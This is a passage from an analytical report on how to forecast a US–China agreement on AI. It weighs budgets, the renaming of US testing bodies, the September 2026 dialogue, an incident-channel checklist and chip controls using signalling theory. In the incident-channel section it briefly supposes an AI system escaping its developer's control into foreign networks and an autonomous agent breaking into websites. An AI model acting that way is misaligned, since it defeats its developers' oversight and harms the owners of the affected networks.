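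Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. They also have evidence that it had little influence to lose. Earlier in 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Testers who worked near these people might at least be included in their discussions.

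Both predictions could come true, since the centre's findings could have more influence inside government while outsiders see fewer of them. A permanent director with technical experience, a request from the president for more money, or a release that changed because of the centre's tests would support the prediction of greater influence. If a year passes with none of these and no published work, the critics were probably right.

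Congress may also have a say, because the 2026 spending bill barred agencies from shifting funds to relocate offices or employees without congressional approval. An informal reporting line might avoid that rule, which could be one reason to keep the arrangement informal.

The halt in publishing, the removed announcement and the new reporting line probably all happened because White House security officials wanted control of model testing. A forecaster who gave each a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and multiplied the three would cut a 9% forecast of a US–China limit to 4.8%. It is more reasonable to treat them as one observation with a ratio of 0.8, which cuts the forecast to 7.3%.

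### From authorization to appropriation

American budget news is easy to misread because Congress handles permission and money separately. An *authorization* creates a programme or permits spending up to some amount. An *appropriation* is the law that provides the money. If Congress authorized $100 million for the centre and appropriated $10 million, the centre would have $10 million.

| Stage | Sender | What it reveals | Position in late 2026 |
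|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | President | What the administration wants before bargaining | The 2026 request sought deep cuts at NIST |
| Draft authorization | A few members of Congress | That the idea has sponsors | A reported $100m a year for 2027–2029, in a bill under revision |
| Committee vote on authorization | One House committee | How far support crosses party lines | Unanimous in June, at $20m a year for 2027–2032 |
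| Authorization law | Congress and president | Support that a later president can't cancel alone | No law reported |
| Committee appropriations bill | Senators who divide up a fixed total | What they would give up for the centre | 2027 bill still a draft on 12 November |
| Appropriation law | Congress and president | Money the department may spend | Up to $10m for 2026 |
| Hiring and spending | Commerce Department | What the centre can do | No permanent director in November |

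The House Science Committee approved its bill on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would write the centre into law. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Transformer adds that a procedural rule tied such bills to a ceiling, then $20 million, set by the House Appropriations Committee.

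The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties value the centre, but weak evidence about limits, because the bill would mainly make permanent what the centre already does. The vote also required no trade-offs, since authorizing money doesn't take it from anything else. Appropriators do have to make trade-offs, because they work within a fixed total. A forecaster should therefore give an appropriation of $20 million more weight than an authorization of $100 million.

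The larger figure, $100 million a year for three years, comes from a broader AI bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hoped to pass the bill, which dates from the summer, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

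She has good reason to wait. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. A bill that failed in December could return stronger in January, so its failure would be poor evidence that Congress had lost interest. The president could still veto any bill Congress passed.

The Senate's 2027 appropriations bill is further behind than its date suggests. The Senate Appropriations Committee released it on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year it is meant to fund, and marked the text as a draft for the committee's own use. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in its opening summary, alongside quantum computing and weather research. Senators give up nothing by offering such general support, but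 they give up more when they commit to specific amounts, because each one leaves less for other programmes.

One such amount is the $414.2 million that the committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced technology. That is about 41 times the centre's 2026 ceiling. The bureau has far more to do than test AI models, but the amount is consistent with Congress being more willing to pay for keeping technology from China than for measuring what the technology does.

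### Three senders and one signature

The president, the Commerce Department and Congress have sent conflicting signals, and averaging them into a single American position would hide the disagreement.

Trump's signals mostly favour speed. The official website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race and adds, "We intend to win it." Yet his administration also forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, a severe restriction on an American company. This shows the government will interfere with a commercial release. But the suspension only kept a capability from foreigners, and a government that wanted to stay ahead without accepting limits on itself would have done the same.

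The Commerce Department's actions have been mixed. It kept the centre testing after two name changes and a change of president. It has also approved sales of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by May. In November it moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A forecaster could cite the approvals to argue that the US was warming to China, or the new rule to argue the opposite.

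Congress has been friendlier to testing than either, and often more hostile to China. It protected NIST's budget and asked why the centre had stopped publishing. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decided to restrict models, and called for a process set in law. Leaders of both parties in the House backed adding new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Members who want stricter oversight of American AI may therefore not want a bargain with Beijing.

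These senders are not equally important for a substantive agreement, because only the president can conclude one, though Congress may have to approve or fund it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the president is willing and, independently, a 50% chance that Congress would cooperate, so the chance of both is 5%. If the midterm elections raised the chance of a cooperative Congress to 80%, the chance of both would rise to 8%. If instead the chance that the president is willing doubled to 20%, the chance of both would rise to 10%.

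### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors who would check whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from breaking into other computers. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing".

For the government, the accord is close to pure cheap talk. The government gave up no money or freedom of action, and by November it had not said how it would monitor the companies. An administration that opposed all limits might even prefer the accord to doing nothing, because it could cite the accord whenever Congress proposed a law. The likelihood ratio for a substantive agreement is therefore about 1.

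The companies pay a little more because auditors cost money every year. That makes their promise an installment cost, as long as they keep hiring auditors. But AI companies can restrict what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The Federal Trade Commission may be the most likely source of a penalty, since it can act against deceptive business claims. A company would therefore risk more by falsely claiming to have passed an audit than by quietly going without one.

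Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head. He leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

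The force is a costlier signal than the accord because it uses senior officials' time, though all four have other demanding jobs. Its stated task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and a government could create such a body whether or not it planned to negotiate. If the force settled which department represents Washington on AI, it would remove one practical obstacle to talks but would not make the government more willing to hold them. The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science council. If Trump adopted a recommendation that his donors or officials disliked, that would be a stronger signal than the force.

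### Whether the names predicted anything

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, provides no new money and gives the centre no new duties. Its stated aim is a name that better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

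The centre was using its third name within two weeks of this order, almost certainly because of it. Many offices that have nothing to do with safety also changed their wording. NIST had retitled its general page on AI by the day after the order. The State Department extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles, according to an internal cable reported by DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

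The change took real effort at NASA. In *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) used internal documents and recordings to describe the rush to revise the agency's communications and digital systems. The work is a sunk cost, but it would have taken the same effort whatever the government thought about limits, so a forecaster can't use it to infer the government's position on them.

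The table sets the American names beside the British ones.

| | UK: AI Safety Institute | UK: AI Security Institute | US: AI Safety Institute | US: CAISI | US: CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Nov 2023–Feb 2025 | Since Feb 2025 | Nov 2023–June 2025 | June 2025–autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Purpose given or implied by the name | Safety of advanced AI | Serious risks to security | Safety of advanced AI | Standards and innovation | The same, in the president's new wording |
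| Money | £100m at the start | £66m a year; £240m and £120m announced since | Up to $10m for 2024 | Up to $10m for 2026, plus about $5m of a loan | $10m a year |
| Staff | No comparable count | More than 100 technical staff | No comparable count | Less than a third of the UK total | No permanent head; plan to move three officials |
| Legal powers over companies | None | None | None | None | None |
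| Output | Published tests | Published tests and research | Published tests | Published tests until June 2026 | Internal tests only |

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025. The change did not bring cuts in Britain, which later announced more money for its institute. In the United States, the funding ceiling stayed at $10 million and the loan added a little. By 2026, despite the similar name changes, the British institute had roughly six to eight times the budget of the American one.

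The US centre adopted its third name after two directors had left and publication had been suspended for more than three months, so the change had little predictive value. A forecaster who tracked changes of director and published reports would have noticed the decline in June or July, well before the new name appeared.

Three renamings are too few to prove that names never matter, and the British one did correctly signal that the institute would not work on bias. The House Science bill would rename the American centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If it passes, the $20 million a year and the legal basis it provides will deserve more attention than the return of the word "security".

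## Checking whether joint promises are funded, staffed and kept

The British and American institutes spend their money at home, where it is useful even if no agreement follows. A government benefits less from a body it shares with a rival, so funding one is better evidence that it wants to cooperate. In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A forecaster can check how much money and staff they have committed to either since then.

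### Paying to join

In the earlier example of a testing programme, domestic benefits made the cost low enough for an insincere government to pay. A joint body brings fewer such benefits. A government that spent $10 million on its own laboratory for testing AI models might gain $9 million in benefits, such as safer networks, even if no other country cooperated. The same spending on a laboratory run jointly with a rival might bring only $2 million in benefits, because the rival would see the results and have a say over the staff. The net cost would be $8 million instead of $1 million, so an insincere government would be less likely to pay it.

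Joint spending is easier to check because a partner will usually complain if the other side doesn't pay its share. But a country that hosts an international body gains prestige and influence, and any member can use the meetings to learn about its rivals. A forecaster should subtract those benefits when judging how costly a signal the spending is.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, argues that joining an institution can reveal which states are reliable even if the institution is too weak to make all of them keep their word. In her model, a state decides whether to join, another state decides whether to cooperate with it, and the first state then either keeps its promise or cheats. Keeping the promise is worth *b*ᵣ to a reliable state and a smaller amount, *b*ᵤ, to an unreliable one. Cheating brings either of them *a*, minus a penalty *c* that the institution imposes. The institution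 binds weakly when

*b*ᵤ < *a* − *c* < *b*ᵣ,

because a reliable state then keeps its promise and an unreliable one cheats. If joining is free, both kinds of state join, and the other state can't tell them apart. Martin then adds an entry cost, *z*, which the state pays before anyone cooperates. Only reliable states join when

*a* − *c* < *z* < *b*ᵣ.

For example, suppose keeping the promise is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one, while cheating brings 10 and the penalty is 6. Cheating is then worth 4. If the other state cooperates with whoever joins, the results are:

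| Entry cost | Reliable state's net gain | Unreliable state's net gain | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Both |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | Reliable only |
| 7 | −1 | −3 | Neither |

The other state takes a risk when entry is free. If it would gain 4 from honest cooperation and lose 6 from being cheated, it should cooperate only if it is more than 60% sure that the new member is reliable.

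Martin's main example is world trade. Former colonies could join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with almost no bargaining. Since the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, applicants have had to cut tariffs and rewrite laws before joining. Another example is peacekeeping. Lightly armed peacekeepers can't stop a government from restarting a civil war, but a government that lets them in gives up some control over its territory. Martin and Page Fortna tested this idea on 64 cases from civil wars between 1989 and 1997 and found substantial support for it.

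The evidence is mixed. Martin cites a study of investment treaties by Yoram Haftel, which found that foreign investment rose only after both countries had ratified a treaty, not when they had merely signed it. That suggests the binding part of those treaties mattered more than the signal. Martin's paper is a draft, and she calls her trade evidence preliminary.

Her model predicts that bodies with no entry cost will attract many members, who will often break their promises. But an entry cost, like a pledge, fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. If a secret lead in AI were worth 100 instead of 10, even the reliable state would cheat, and no entry cost could distinguish it from an unreliable one. An incident channel avoids this problem because a government gains much less by misusing it, but for the same reason, joining one reveals less about whether a government would accept limits.

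### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China have started AI talks before and let them lapse. Presidents Biden and Xi authorised the first round when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held it in Geneva in May 2024.

Both governments sent officials from a wide range of departments. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists Chinese officials from the ministries for science, industry and economic planning, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American officials came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. A director-general from China's foreign ministry and two American officials of roughly similar rank chaired the meeting together.

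The Chinese foreign ministry called the exchange "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but also objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

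A forecaster should ignore the adjectives in official accounts. China's commerce ministry called its trade talks with the United States "candid, in-depth, and constructive" in September 2026 and used the same words for farm trade talks that November, as quoted in Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

The November 2024 statement in Lima was a better result, but accounts of it differ. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, while other reports describe a narrower principle that humans will decide whether to use the weapons. An army could follow the narrower principle and still use AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response. Neither president gave the other a way to check that he was keeping the commitment.

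The talks then stopped. Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them, but it didn't seem particularly interested. The next official AI dialogue took place 28 months after Geneva. A first meeting is therefore weak evidence that governments will keep talking, and a second is better evidence.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. In May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that the White House had not yet formally announced it, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American delegation,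 but the two sides had not settled the agenda or the other participants.

The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

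A vice-premier and a Treasury secretary far outrank the officials who chaired the Geneva talks, and their time is scarce. But they were already meeting about tariffs, so adding AI to the agenda required little extra effort. A separate trip by either of them would have been a stronger signal.

Tying AI to trade also makes the talks easier to disrupt. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might collapse too, even if neither government had changed its mind about AI. But the arrangement gives the dialogue regular meetings and support staff, which the Geneva talks lacked.

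### The September texts

The White House and the Chinese State Council published matching announcements within a day of each other at the end of Xi's visit. The table lists the small differences between them, using the wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
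| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The difference between "by" and "in" affects how a forecaster should score the promise. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. A meeting in December would miss both.

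The governments also gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*), and Chinese texts have continued to use "artificial intelligence". The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what the other accepted.

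Even the number of meetings is in doubt. The Chinese commerce ministry counted the September exchange as the first, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, describes talks in November as "inaugural". A forecaster who relied on both could count the November meeting twice, as the launch of the dialogue and as its continuation.

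A similar error is to update the forecast every time officials repeat a promise. In May the presidents agreed to hold a dialogue, their governments announced it again in September, and Bessent promoted it again in November. If the promise has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, counting it three times gives a combined ratio of 1.33. Only new details, such as the incident channel in September, justify another update.

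### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These aims were fairly specific, and a forecaster could have looked for them in the official accounts nine days later.

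The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any military use of AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but presents human control as something Xi called for, not something the two men agreed on.

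The following day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times quoted him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Software that chose to fire on a single truck would break the first rule but probably not the second.

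"Involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

Xinhua's account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's, and VOA found no written statement that included the agreement. On the same day in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a declaration that a nuclear war "must never be fought", which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes. Their officials could evidently agree on a text when the leaders wanted one, so a lack of time or drafting staff is not a convincing explanation for why VOA found nothing in writing.

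Suppose 30% of firm summit agreements appear in no written statement, compared with 90% of friendly remarks that an official later describes as an agreement. The absence of any written mention then has a likelihood ratio of one-third, so a forecaster who began with a 50% chance that the presidents had made a firm agreement should lower it to 25%.

Trump went further than Bessent at a press conference on 20 November, when he said that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". This was a change for Trump, who had said that regulation would help China win, though at the same press conference he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that the announcement came without any content, date or method of enforcement. Trump also had domestic reasons to sound concerned, including a series of technology outages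 and midterm voters who disliked the spread of data centres.

### Whether the November exchange took place

United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next exchange for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month. Both were published before the 27th, so neither shows whether the officials met. A forecaster in December should mark the exchange as unknown until either government publishes an account of it or confirms a delay.

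"Unknown" and "missed" should affect a forecast differently. Suppose 90% of governments on the way to an agreement would hold such a meeting on time, and so would 80% of the rest. A confirmed meeting then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, and raises a 9% forecast to about 10%. A confirmed failure to meet has a ratio of 10/20, or 0.5, and lowers the same 9% forecast to about 5%. Until either is confirmed, the forecast should stay close to 9%.

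Other groups from the same summits did meet in November. The Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed to create in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing ten days later, and China's commerce ministry published a short account the day after the meeting ended. It is fair to expect similar speed from the AI dialogue, though farm trade is an easier subject. If officials met on 27 November, an account should have appeared within days.

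Even a successful meeting would probably have produced little more than an exchange of views. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA in the autumn that the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### A delivery checklist for the incident channel

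A working channel requires more than a communiqué. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff to do this work.

The table lists these needs as a checklist. An item is "unmet" if the latest public accounts show it is missing, and "unknown" if the governments could have done it without telling anyone.

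| Item | What would count | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named offices | Each side names the office that sends and receives alerts | Unmet: Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but the September texts name no office |
| Staff | Each side assigns technical people to the channel | Unknown |
| Alert thresholds | A written list of incidents that require a call | Unmet: neither government has said what would trigger an alert |
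| Duties on companies | A law or order makes AI companies report incidents | US: unmet at federal level, where the main arrangements are voluntary. China: unknown |
| Test | The two sides run a drill | Unknown |
| First use | One side alerts the other to a real incident | Unknown |

None of the items is confirmed as met. That isn't damning less than three months after the announcement, but the longer the items marked "unmet" stay that way, the stronger the evidence against serious intent. The American side also has a staffing problem, because its testing centre had no permanent head in November.

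Some of these items are easier to fake than others. A government can name an office quickly, but agreeing on thresholds is harder because each side has to reveal what it fears. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests a lower threshold that would cover an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country, which would require companies to admit to many more failures.

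Duties on companies are probably the most informative item in the short run. They impose costs on firms with money and political influence, and they remain in place after the summit. But a government may want to hear about accidents for domestic reasons, so these duties don't prove that it wants limits.

When the channel is first used, it matters whose system caused the incident. Washington gives up nothing by complaining about a Chinese model. But if it warned Beijing that an American system had escaped its developer's control and reached Chinese networks, it would expose a weakness to its main rival. A government that planned to use the channel only to collect information would avoid making such a call. Outsiders, however, might not hear of the call for years.

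The two countries' military channels are more established. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* names the head of each delegation and calls this the group's first meeting, whereas the Chinese defence ministry calls it the fourth. Their navies and air forces have a separate group on safety at sea, which met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. The group reviewed how well both sides had followed existing rules and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

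These groups have named officials, repeated meetings and rules to review. Even so, Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News reports that contacts remained limited. An AI channel could meet every item on the checklist and still go unanswered during a crisis over Taiwan.

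### Three wider bodies

The same checks apply to bodies with more members, though a scientific panel has no use for alert thresholds.

The international network of AI institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. Members have tested models together, so the network has done some of its job. In December 2025 it dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. As with the national institutes, whether the joint tests continue is more informative than the new name. Members mainly pay for their own work, and each institute can use what it learns at home. The network therefore adds to the capacity for verification, but it doesn't show that the United States and China would use that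 capacity together.

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, and the dialogue is open to every UN member. The UN secretariat supports both with its existing resources and voluntary contributions. Taking part is therefore almost free, and Martin's model predicts wide membership in such cases. The American vote against the panel's appointments in February 2026 was more informative than most countries' support. China says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, but this position requires it to give up little while the UN has no power to limit anyone's laboratories.

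China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal came with no published budget or list of members. A secretariat in Shanghai would bring China prestige and influence over the agenda, so Chinese spending on it, like spending at home, would be weak evidence of commitment to cooperation. Giving other members control over the staff, or letting the organisation inspect Chinese laboratories, would be stronger evidence.

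| Body | United States and China both members? | Secretariat | Joint budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | No, China was not a founding member | Britain coordinates | Members mostly fund their own work |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Both can join the dialogue; the panel consists of individuals | UN staff | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unknown | Proposed for Shanghai | Unknown |

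None of these arrangements gives the United States and China a jointly funded staff with the power to check whether each country keeps its promises. Agreeing to fund such a staff would be much stronger evidence of commitment than attending another meeting.

### The chip rule and the talks

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. It also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

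The rule was a costlier act than anything Washington had done for the dialogue. American chip-makers and foreign data centres that use their products stood to lose customers, and the timing risked spoiling a summit that Trump wanted to go well. A forecaster who compared these acts only by cost would conclude that the United States was moving away from an agreement.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. The man leading the AI dialogue with Beijing therefore also runs a department that helped to write the new restrictions. The Treasury's talks and Commerce's tighter controls look like a single policy of reducing shared dangers while keeping China behind, rather than a quarrel between departments. Cui Fan, a professor at a Beijing university, described American policy in much the same way to Global Times.

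The rule is good evidence that Washington will make sacrifices to deny China computing power, but not that it would limit its own AI. It could be willing to do both. A government that wanted a verified cap on training would also want to stop companies from secretly renting chips abroad, and might feel safer accepting a cap while it was ahead. The rule also had a domestic cause, as officials were under pressure to look strict.

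The rule's effect on Beijing is clearer evidence against an agreement. Export controls were the Chinese delegation's main complaint in Geneva, and new ones strengthen Beijing's suspicion that American proposals are meant to hold China back. Still, Washington had earlier eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, as DigiChina's *Forum* describes, and it could later loosen the November rule too.

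The same officials chose to hold talks and tighten chip controls, so a forecaster should score the two acts together. If 45% of governments heading for an agreement would tighten controls while talking to their rival, and 50% of other governments would, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, which lowers a 9% forecast to 8.2%. Suppose a forecaster instead gave the talks a ratio of 1.1 and the controls a ratio of 0.5, simply because the controls were the costlier signal. Multiplying these ratios would cut the forecast to 5.2% and treat one policy as two independent pieces of evidence.

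The chip rule also changes how to interpret what China did next. Xi met Trump three days later, but he could hardly have avoided it, since he was hosting a summit that Trump was already due to attend. China could more easily have refused to send officials to the AI exchange on 27 November. Without the rule, the chance of China attending was perhaps 90% if its government was willing to accept limits and 80% if it wasn't, a ratio of 1.1. Because the rule was a public affront, those figures might fall to 80% and 50%, a ratio of 1.6. If China did attend, that is therefore stronger evidence of willingness to accept limits than it would have been without the rule.

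## Testing the theory against alliances and arms control

If signalling theory is right, governments that give up a lot to make a promise, or would lose a lot by breaking it, should behave differently from governments that only talk. Political scientists have tested this mainly on alliances and military threats, because they can count attacks and concessions over many decades. There are fewer arms control cases, but they are closer to the kind of agreement the United States and China would have to reach on AI.

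### Alliance treaties and nuclear weapons abroad

A nuclear power can show that it will defend an ally by signing a treaty, which in theory ties its hands, or by stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's soil, which sinks costs. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared the two in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*. They used declassified documents and other historical sources to find all 23 publicly known foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000, then checked whether the host countries suffered fewer attacks than others.

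The difference was statistically negligible. But having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections against attack, and worked far better than an ordinary military alliance. Fuhrmann and Sechser conclude that public commitments deter attackers better than foreign deployments do, even though critics dismiss treaties as "scraps of paper".

This evidence favours tied hands over sunk costs, but nuclear powers did not choose the host countries at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that an endangered ally faces an 8% chance of attack each year without foreign nuclear weapons and 5% with them, while a safer ally faces 5% without them. If only the endangered ally hosts the weapons, both allies would suffer attacks equally often, and the weapons would look useless even though they prevented three in every eight attacks on their host. Researchers can adjust for this only as far as they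 can measure how endangered each country was.

*Being There*, a draft paper by Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), reached a different result for American forces in general. Using yearly data since the Second World War, they found that deterrence worked better for allies that had a larger share of US military capabilities on their territory. Forces stationed near an ally, but not in it, made deterrence more likely to fail. They argue that no country can put its forces everywhere, so where it puts them reveals which allies it values most. Forces offshore could go to any of several allies, so an attacker can hope that they will go elsewhere.

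The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Gartzke and Kagotani's explanation is also a reason to look at how a government divides scarce resources. If an AI testing institute had 100 specialists and moved 15 of them from domestic work to a joint project with China, the move would reveal a priority that a larger budget for the whole institute would not.

If Reiter is right that alliance treaties seldom bind governments, and Snyder and Borghard are right that voters seldom punish empty threats, something else must explain why nuclear alliances deter attacks. Perhaps nuclear powers sign treaties with countries they would defend anyway, and attackers know it. Forecasters could then use a treaty to predict what a government will do, even though the treaty wouldn't force it to do anything. But they should expect the signal to lose its value when the government's interests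 change.

### Costly threats

A compellent threat demands that another state change what it is doing. Studies of coercion examine whether such threats succeed more often when the threatening state backs them with a costly move, such as mobilising troops.

The results have changed as the data improved. *Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), a master's thesis, found that larger sunk costs made no difference to the outcome of a crisis, while any element of tied hands made the target more likely to comply. Land, naval and air forces seemed equally effective. *Flying to Fail* (Post 2019) examined 210 cases and found that threats backed by air power succeeded less often than threats backed by ships or ground troops.

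Aircraft are a cheap signal in several ways. Sending them costs less money and risks fewer lives, and withdrawing them does a leader less political damage. They are also less likely to set off an unplanned clash, and they change the local balance of forces less. The result fits signalling theory, but because these differences occur together, it doesn't show which of them matters.

In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser tried to determine why mobilising forces makes threats more effective. They confirmed that it does, and concluded that the reason is probably the change in the local military balance rather than the political difficulty of backing down. Slantchev's model allows for both mechanisms.

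Training inspectors may likewise make an AI agreement more likely only because it makes the agreement easier to carry out. If so, a forecaster should count the training as evidence of capacity and not count it again as evidence of willingness.

Some evidence also contradicts the idea that costlier threats work better. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that the United States has struggled to coerce weak states since the Cold War because drones, contractors and volunteer soldiers have made force too cheap to prove resolve. She found that American threats succeeded in 55% of cases during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that the comparison rests on 11 Cold War cases and 8 later ones, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.198).

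He also disputes three of the Cold War successes. A nuclear threat against China in 1953 may never have reached the Chinese. A naval deployment in 1970 was meant to keep the Soviet Union out of a war, not to drive Syria out of Jordan. After the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, Hanoi signed almost the same agreement it had accepted three months earlier. Without those three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser accepts that the cases are ambiguous. The sample is too small to settle the question, since recoding three cases can remove the whole effect.

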